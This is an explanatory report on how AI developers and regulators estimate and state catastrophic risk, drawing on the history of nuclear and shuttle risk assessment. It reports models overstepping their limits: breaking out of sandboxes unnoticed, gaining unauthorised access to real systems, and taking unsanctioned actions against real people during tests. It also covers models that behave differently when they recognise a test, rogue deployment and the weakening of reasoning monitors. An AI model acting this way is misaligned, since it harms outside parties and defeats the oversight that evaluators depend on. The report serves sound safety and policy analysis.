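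By August, the argument had grown to eight claims. Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had severe misalignment that was pervasive and unknown to the company. If they had such misalignment, it thought catastrophic harm was only "somewhat likely" to be averted, so the argument for safety depends heavily on the first judgement. Anthropic listed several ways that judgement could be wrong: the models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and they might recognise tests more often than it thinks.

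### Outside reviews

METR has reviewed several of these assessments, including an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

METR was harsher about automated research, where Anthropic had also rated the risk "very low". Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that rating. An unsupported rating leaves readers not knowing how large the risk is, but it is not evidence that the risk is high.

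A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. In a larger study, METR examined newly trained models inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies could start a "minimal" rogue deployment, meaning they could run for their own purposes without the company's approval.

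This is compatible with a "low" rating, because METR asked whether models could do something on a small scale, not how likely they are to contribute to a catastrophe. But a developer can no longer justify that rating by arguing that the first step is impossible.

Other outsiders have had to work from published documents. Commenting on the Mythos 5.2 system card, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low but called such ratings "a function of vibes". He noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

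### Test rates for Claude Mythos 5.2

The test results behind the ratings include many numbers, unlike the ratings themselves. Several tests of Mythos 5.2 used a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that limits what a model can reach. The figures below for Anthropic's own tests come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). AISI's figures come from *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技.

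| Tester | What the tester counted | Mythos 5.2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox | 3.1% of scenarios | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5: 39% |
| AISI | Left a weak simulated sandbox without setting off an alert, when told to try | 45% of attempts, leaving out refusals | Earlier models: below 15% |
| AISI | Considered whether it was in a test | 96% of runs | – |
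| Anthropic | Awareness of a test affected a significant choice | 43% of transcripts | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |

The first two rows are compatible because a model can break rules less often even as its ability to break them grows. Anthropic measured how often the model overstepped, and Mythos 5.2 did so far less often than Mythos 5. AISI measured ability by telling the model to get out, and Mythos 5.2 succeeded far more often than earlier models.

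The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If it tried in all the others, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, in the weakest of its simulated sandboxes. When escaping required the most complex actions, the monitor caught nearly every case.

None of these figures measures how often failures happen in the real world, because each depends on the situations the testers chose. That choice can greatly change the rate, as four incidents show. In these incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which the model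 might have had internet access, or one incident per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the four known incidents, or one per 120 million.

A fifth incident happened at AISI, whose staff had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

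One could therefore put the rate of serious misbehaviour at 1 in 5, 1 in 47,000 or 1 in 120 million, and each figure would be correct for the transcripts it covers. To estimate a yearly risk, an assessor would also need to know how often each kind of situation arises in real use and how often an incident would grow into something much worse. Four or five contained incidents provide very little evidence about the second of these.

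### Models that recognise tests

Tests can also understate the failure rate if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the figure for Mythos 5.2, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of about 0.3%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real use, the real rate will be about 4.5%, or 15 times as high.

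A clean record is also less informative when the model suspects it is being tested. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 3 million clean runs, only the other 120,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate in that condition is 1 in 40,000 rather than 1 in a million.

These calculations assume that suspicion makes models behave better, and nobody has measured how much it does. A model that considers whether something is a test also may not conclude that it is, or act on that conclusion. In the 43% of transcripts in Anthropic's audit, investigators who examined the model's internal workings linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness affected the model's behaviour, including whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

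If a model behaves badly in a test because it thinks nobody real will get hurt, the test could overstate how often it would knowingly harm someone. AISI's investigators found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated. They also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

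Newer models have behaved better in tests based on that incident. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause matters for a risk estimate because the effects of better training should carry over to real use, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not.

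Testers have usually tried to settle such questions by reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. For example, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reported. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. One of the four claims behind Anthropic's "very low" rating in February was that unwritten reasoning was limited, so a developer reusing that argument would have to check whether the claim still holds. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that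 takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Safety cases

When neither counting nor testing can establish a small probability, engineers often turn to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It starts with a main claim, for example that staff can safely use a given model inside the company for six months with specified safeguards. The authors divide this into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. One might be that the monitor catches at least 95% of attempts to tamper with code, supported by a test in which staff planted such attempts. Reviewers can challenge the evidence for each claim or look for dangers the argument leaves out.

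Anthropic's Risk Reports already have much of this structure. In September 2026, OpenAI treated safety cases as an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how OpenAI introduced them in November. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

A safety case can be useful without a probability, because its writers have to state their assumptions. Anthropic's argument, for example, includes the claim that models can't undermine their own tests, so a reader knows to check that claim first. But a safety case can show that a system is acceptably safe only if someone has decided how much risk to accept.

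### Whether confidence can have a number

Safety engineers disagree about whether to put a number on how much they trust such an argument. The case for doing so is that doubt about the argument is often a larger source of risk than the danger it describes:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose an argument concludes that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million. Its authors are 99% sure that it is sound, and if it is flawed, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 91,000, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A developer with a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 a year would be slightly over it, even though the argument's conclusion is well within it. Lowering the argument's estimate to 1 in a billion would barely change the total.

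Critics reply that nobody knows how to derive the 99%. In 2017, two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They showed that these methods could give implausible results and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether a critical system was safe to operate.

Anthropic's August report shows why the calculation is difficult. Anthropic gave four arguments against the existence of severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Two of them led it to call such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", and it combined these into "very unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If all four arguments rely on the same evidence, they justify nothing lower than 10%. If they are fully independent, and one starts from even odds,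 they reduce the probability to about 0.2%. The answers differ by a factor of 44, and choosing between them requires a judgement about how far the four arguments overlap.

Even without giving a number, Anthropic had to make a judgement about overlap to arrive at "very unlikely", and readers can't see how it did so. The critics are right that a figure such as 99.3% would be false precision, but a range from 0.2% to 10% would have shown the uncertainty and still ruled out some answers.

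Developers could also learn from experience how much to trust their arguments. If a company recorded every supporting claim in its safety cases and later found that 5 out of 100 were wrong, it would have some basis for deciding how confident to be in the next claim. This would work better for narrow claims, such as those about how much a monitor catches, than for the claim that no catastrophe will happen.

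### Evaluators inside the companies

Safety cases depend on evidence that is mostly internal to the developer, and a reviewer who sees only what the developer selects can't tell what is missing. Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outside evaluators much closer access in late 2026.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

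OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, these evaluators are there because the companies invited them, and none of the announced terms lets them stop a release. They can report that an argument is weak or a safeguard failed, but they have no stated risk tolerance to check the companies against.

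Still, this kind of access can improve the estimates. Embedded evaluators could count near misses, check how many transcripts a search covered and see which tests the developer left out of its report. Preparing material for outsiders can also help. Because Anthropic's staff were gathering records to share with METR, they found the transcripts that the company's first search had missed, which revealed the fourth incident.

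## How nuclear power and spaceflight handled early, unreliable numbers

Nuclear engineers also argued for years about whether their science was mature enough to quantify risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full estimate of reactor risk in 1975, stopped vouching for its overall figure in 1979, and adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. Both people who want AI developers to state numbers and people who think early numbers mislead can cite this history.

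### Reactor safety before probabilities

The first US regulators, at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), did without probabilities. They listed the accidents they considered credible, such as a loss of outside power, and required designs that could cope with each one. They also relied on distance. In the late 1940s a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius that depended on its power:

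radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

A reactor of 250,000 kilowatts would need a five-mile zone. According to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), a history published by the NRC, the committee argued that such caution was necessary because so little was known. The rule soon proved unworkable because the zones around the weapons reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, extended beyond the site.

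In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford operation proposed estimating the probability of each small malfunction that could lead to a disaster, then combining those probabilities. The company gave up on producing realistic figures after eight months, because its staff couldn't think of every way a reactor could fail and none of its statisticians or engineers knew both reactors and statistics.

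Four years later, an AEC study found that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people. Some experts refused to estimate its probability because any answer would suggest that such a number was possible. Experts polled on the question estimated it at around one in a million per reactor-year, but the AEC added that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

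When the AEC updated that study in 1965, a contractor calculated the yearly chance of a major reactor accident as between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC found this unbelievable and never published the update.

It attributed much of the error to common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If they fail independently, both will fail once in a million attempts. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both, they will fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, or 100 times as often.

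### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1970 a senator critical of nuclear power asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused, but it committed to a new study and recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to lead it. Rasmussen warned that the data might be too poor for accurate results. One AEC adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team used event trees to trace how accidents could unfold at two plants, and fault trees to calculate how often safety systems would fail. The team worked from failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, and from rates of human error, so it could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if none ever had. It then examined 140,000 combinations of possible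 radiation releases, weather records and census data.

| Event | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor core melts | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

Early deaths are those within about a year, so the table leaves out later deaths from cancer. The team thought its probabilities could be five times too high or too low. In the summary, it wrote that 100 reactors were as likely to kill 1,000 Americans as a meteor was. It did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, and said that "a broader segment of society" should decide.

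### The Lewis review and the retreat of 1979

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC responded by appointing seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. They couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain the margins of error were "greatly understated".

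The panel found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which made reactors look more dangerous, but had probably underestimated common-cause failures, which made them look safer. The panel was also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded. It thought the summary, the part most politicians and members of the public read, described the study poorly.

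Where data were lacking, the panel advised using the method to map how accidents could happen, giving upper and lower bounds where possible and stating the limits of knowledge. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience alone could establish. When the study came out in 1975, the industry had about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation without a melt. By the rule of three, that record supports an upper bound of 1.5% per reactor-year on the chance of a melt. That is 300 times the study's estimate, so the case for any rate below the bound rested on calculation.

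In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the consultancy Science Applications, Inc. disagreed about the direction of the error and thought the study's average was most likely 12 times too high. But it also thought the error ranges were 13 times too narrow, so both reviews found the study overconfident.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. The *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". In the same statement, the commission supported wider use of the method. It told staff they could use the study's numbers to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

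### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Pumps failed, and coolant slowly escaped through a relief valve that had stuck open. Operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps the reactor needed. The containment building kept in nearly all the radiation.

Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks and human error were important sources of risk. Six months before the accident at Three Mile Island, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this conclusion. Rasmussen's team had not predicted the exact sequence of events, and it had studied a different reactor design. Still, its ranking of dangers proved useful, even though the NRC had just called its estimate of overall risk unreliable.

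The accident is weaker evidence about the total. If an average of about 60 US reactors were running between the study and the accident, the industry had reached roughly 400 reactor-years of operation by the time of the accident. The chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 10% at the top of the study's range. An accident that early suggests the estimate was too low, but one event can't show by how much.

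### Eleven years to a stated goal

Engineers proposed numerical limits before anyone had a full estimate to compare with them. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the idea to F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, who suggested a limit in 1967. AEC staff proposed a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years in 1973, two years before the Reactor Safety Study came out.

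After Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety urged the agency to set safety goals, and drafted some in 1980, with numerical limits on risk. The committee treated setting the limits as mainly a social and political task, separate from estimating the risks. It also designed the limits to work with uncertain estimates. Each had an upper value that no plant should exceed and a lower value to aim for. The committee set separate limits on how often a core could melt and on the chance of a large release of radioactive material if it did, so that a plant couldn't depend on a single very small probability.

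The NRC proposed its own goals in 1982, began a two-year trial in 1983 and adopted a final policy in August 1986. That was almost 11 years after the Reactor Safety Study and 29 years after the AEC had called the probability unknowable.

Under the policy, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to people's lives and health, and two limits define what counts as significant. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Using 1969 figures, Rasmussen's team put an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600, which would make the first limit about 1 in 1.6 million per year.

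During the trial, the NRC also had a limit of one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years, which it dropped from the final policy. The Reactor Safety Study estimated half that rate, with a possible error of a factor of five, so its estimate couldn't establish that reactors met the limit.

The NRC avoided this problem by limiting the goals' role. It barred their use in licensing during the trial. After 1986, it let staff use them to judge whether its regulations were strict enough, but told operators that meeting the goals did not excuse them from any existing rule. According to an NRC policy paper, the goals were never a regulation but shaped the cost-benefit analyses staff use to decide whether to require improvements at existing plants. A mistaken estimate could therefore distort the NRC's priorities, but an operator couldn't use one to avoid a requirement such as building a containment.

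### Calculated and observed accidents

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared the industry's calculations with the accident record and concluded that the record rules them out with very high confidence. A rough check of the 1975 figure gives a less clear answer. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 implies one expected core melt. The three famous accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, melted five cores, three of them at Fukushima.

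Counting each accident once, the chance of three or more is about 8%, which could be bad luck. The chance of five or more core melts is about 0.4% if they are treated as independent events, which would nearly refute the estimate. Counting accidents is more reasonable, since one tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Neither check is entirely fair, because Rasmussen's team studied only American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. The anti-nuclear group WISE cites a much higher count of about 20 core melts since the early 1950s, but that total includes military reactors.

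Later calculations gave much lower accident rates for new designs. The French manufacturer Areva claimed one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR, and Westinghouse claimed about one per 2 million for its AP1000. WISE's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana, who calls such estimates misleading. In a 1990 study of five plants, the NRC had already advised caution about any calculated rate below one per 100,000 reactor-years, partly because engineers kept discovering kinds of failure that earlier analysts had missed.

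The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that risk analysts assume plants always follow safety rules, although operators report more than a thousand violations a year. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) are less critical in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They consider the calculations least reliable for estimating the overall level of risk and would supplement them with statistics on real accidents and near misses.

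Regulators have responded to these failures by asking for more calculation. After Fukushima, Japan began requiring operators to carry out and publish a risk assessment every five years, according to Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues.

### NASA's retreat from numbers

Rasmussen's team credited NASA and the Department of Defense with developing many of its methods, but NASA was giving them up at about the same time. According to a popular story, NASA abandoned numerical estimates during the Apollo programme because they made a successful Moon landing look discouragingly unlikely. Bartel confirms that NASA gradually backed away but gives a different reason. NASA had adopted fault trees in the 1960s and found that the resulting numbers had very large uncertainties. Both reasons may have played a part. If the estimates were that low, they were probably too pessimistic, since six of Apollo's seven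 attempts to land succeeded.

NASA's managers made the opposite error with the space shuttle. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, and the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. He reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one.

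By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers'. The engineers' estimate was rough, but accurate enough to show that the managers' was badly wrong.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Rasmussen's team was able to use failure records for pumps and valves to calculate the chance of an accident that had never happened. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no comparable history, and that their systems are not assembled from parts that people designed and understand. Training produces a model's internal structure, and nobody has a blueprint that explains how the model will behave.

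Reactors also stay much the same for decades. Even so, Rasmussen's team refused to multiply its estimate by the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, because it expected those reactors to have different, safer designs. AI models change within months, and a more capable model may be more dangerous than the last. By the time a three-year study of one model was finished, the developer would long since have replaced that model, though parts of the analysis, such as the number of likely attackers, might still apply.

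Another difference is that mechanical failures aren't deliberate. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks. The nuclear precedent therefore offers no example of a successful estimate for deliberate misuse, which is one of the main dangers that AI developers worry about. It also offers none for loss of control, because a reactor can't recognise a safety test and behave differently.

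Nuclear regulators could also rely only a little on their numbers because they already had detailed engineering rules, thick containment buildings and a licensing system. AI developers have fewer such safeguards to protect against a wrong estimate.

AI developers have more operating records to study than early nuclear analysts did. In 1975 Rasmussen's team had about 200 reactor-years of commercial experience, whereas Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for signs of one kind of misbehaviour. Developers can use such records to learn how often small failures happen and which safeguards catch them, but not how often a small failure would become a catastrophe.

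## What laws and codes require developers to state

None of the four main laws and agreements on catastrophic risk from frontier AI requires a developer to state the probability of catastrophe at which it would stop. The Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice require more than the laws in California and New York. Under both, developers must draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, but they can define it in words or by what their models can do.

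| | Legal force | Must the developer state a tolerance? | Must it be numerical? | If the developer doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Voluntary | Yes, as thresholds for intolerable risk | No | No penalty |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Voluntary, but offers a way to comply with the binding AI Act | Yes, as acceptance criteria | No | It must show in some other way that it obeys the Act, or risk a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales |
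| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Binding | No, only its approach to capability thresholds | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | Binding from January 2027 | No, as in California | No | State officials can take action |

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made safety commitments at the Seoul summit, and others had joined them by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and policies, has the full text. Each company promises to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It may keep developing and deploying a model only if it judges that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If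 no safeguards can keep the risks below them, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That is close to a promise to state a risk tolerance and stay within it. But a definition at the end of the document allows companies to base their thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors, and most have chosen capabilities.

This choice fits badly with the promise about residual risk. Safeguards lower a model's risk but not its capabilities, so a model that crosses a capability threshold stays above it however good the safeguards are. The company can then only argue that the risk is acceptable anyway, which requires a second standard that it never promised to publish.

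The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches, "given the evolving state of the science", as long as they publish their reasons. So they already knew in 2024 that the science was immature, but they still promised to set thresholds by the next summit, in early 2025.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), who work on AI security at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that private companies were deciding alone what was safe enough. The commitments call for "input from trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate, but leave the decision to the company. Newman and her colleagues pointed out that food and drug makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. They wanted governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the thresholds, with margins for uncertainty.

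At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government. Neither the EU code nor California's law contains such a threshold.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from frontier capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The independent experts who led the drafting said in a statement, reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

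The code requires signatories to "describe and justify" how they will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must set measurable risk tiers that are "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may add risk estimates to a tier, but don't have to. They may use another kind of criterion only if tiers are unsuitable and the risk is not one the code names in an appendix, such as loss of control.

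The code in effect requires developers to set capability tiers, but probabilities are optional. A developer can satisfy the code by publishing capability tiers and the safeguards for each, without mentioning a probability. Suppose another developer publishes only a pledge to keep the yearly chance that its model leads to a biological attack with 1,000 deaths below 1 in 100,000. That pledge is a complete risk tolerance, but the developer falls short of the code because it has no capability tier.

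The drafters were stricter on one point where the companies' own frameworks are weak. A tier that depends on "meaningful" help to novices is hard to call measurable unless the developer also names a test and a cutoff.

Signatories must also justify how their tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The overall risk is hard to judge without numbers. If a developer rates each of four independent risks "unlikely", the chance that at least one happens in a year is about 4% if "unlikely" means 1% a year, and about 34% if it means 10%.

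### Words or numbers

The AI Act's own definition of risk combines probability and severity, and signatories to the code must estimate both. But their estimates "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The drafters gave three examples of acceptable formats:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a grid in words, such as an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact
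- a grid in numbers, with a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage

A developer that uses the second format can declare an unlikely, high-impact harm acceptable without saying whether "unlikely" means 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. OpenAI uses this freedom in its legal framework, which doesn't define "acceptable levels".

The same passage also requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", which may eventually narrow the permission to use qualitative estimates. If developers came to calculate probabilities routinely, as SaferAI's team did for cyberattacks, a regulator could argue that a bare "unlikely" was no longer state of the art. A developer would reply that the permission is explicit, and probably has the better case on the present wording, since a specific permission usually outweighs a general standard. The regulator's best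 answer is in the code's introductory recitals, where signatories accept that its terms should be read in light of its purpose because AI is changing so fast.

In the code's recitals, signatories also recognise the importance of precaution where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". Gaps in the evidence are therefore a reason for more care under the code, although nobody has quantified how much.

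The code does push companies towards numbers in one place. For each risk with tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions. So a developer must forecast when a dangerous capability will arrive, which is also very uncertain, but need not estimate the probability of harm.

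### The safety margin

When signatories apply their criteria, they must leave a safety margin that allows for later increases in the model's capabilities, errors in the assessment (for instance from weak elicitation), and failures of the safeguards. The code requires this margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure for it.

A developer whose tier begins at a score of 80% on a test might act at 70%. That protects against a score that is slightly too low, but nobody can tell from the two scores how much lower the risk is at 70%. The reasoning is more direct with a numerical tolerance. If a developer will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and its estimates could be too low by a factor of 10, it should go ahead only when its estimate is below 1 in 100,000. The drafters list the past accuracy of similar assessments as something to consider, which is much easier to check when those assessments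 contained numbers.

### What follows from the criteria

Under the code, a company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. Fixed criteria are a real gain, but they don't entirely prevent late changes. A signatory can still update its framework if it records how and why, and gives the EU's AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, would see the change, but a company with a plausible reason could still make it.

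The AI Office also gets much more information than the public. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the Office a report with its risk estimates, its safety margins, a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The report must also compare the risks with safeguards (residual risk) and without them (inherent risk). The company has to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The Office could therefore learn how much risk a company actually tolerates, while the public sees only a word like "acceptable".

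### The first months of EU enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate suspected breaches of these parts of the AI Act and fine companies up to 3% of their annual sales. Its first actions concerned incidents that summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during testing.

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on the Euronews report *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies. She said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

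In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. They had not begun as of 6 December. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

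The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports the Commission's view, since its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout development, before a model reaches the market. But the code is a voluntary aid to complying with the Act and can't extend the Act's scope.

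The Commission's reported questions are about how the companies contain and test their models, and whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. None is about a missing probability estimate. So far, a company that states its criteria only in words has had no reason to fear a fine for doing so.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier AI, before the state passed SB 53. In an analysis for the State Assembly, committee staff called SB 53 "very light-touch" and said it relied on transparency.

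*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a statute read here in AGORA's copy, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including how they define thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Because "could pose" requires only that a catastrophe be possible, a developer can make that decision without considering how likely the catastrophe is.

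The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model. The legislature did not specify what the review must find before deployment. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but may express the results however it likes.

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that publishes no framework, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue, while the EU's rules allow fines of up to 3%.

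That last ground gives companies a reason to be vague. If a developer promises to stop when its estimate of the yearly risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, and then releases a model with an estimate of 1 in 5,000, the violation is obvious. If it promises only that risks will be "adequately mitigated", the attorney general would have to prove that they were not. The statute protects statements that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so an honest estimate should be safe even if it turns out to be wrong. It has no equivalent protection for a developer that breaks its own framework. A company's lawyers could therefore accept publishing an estimate but advise against publishing a tolerance.

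### Deaths and dollars without a probability

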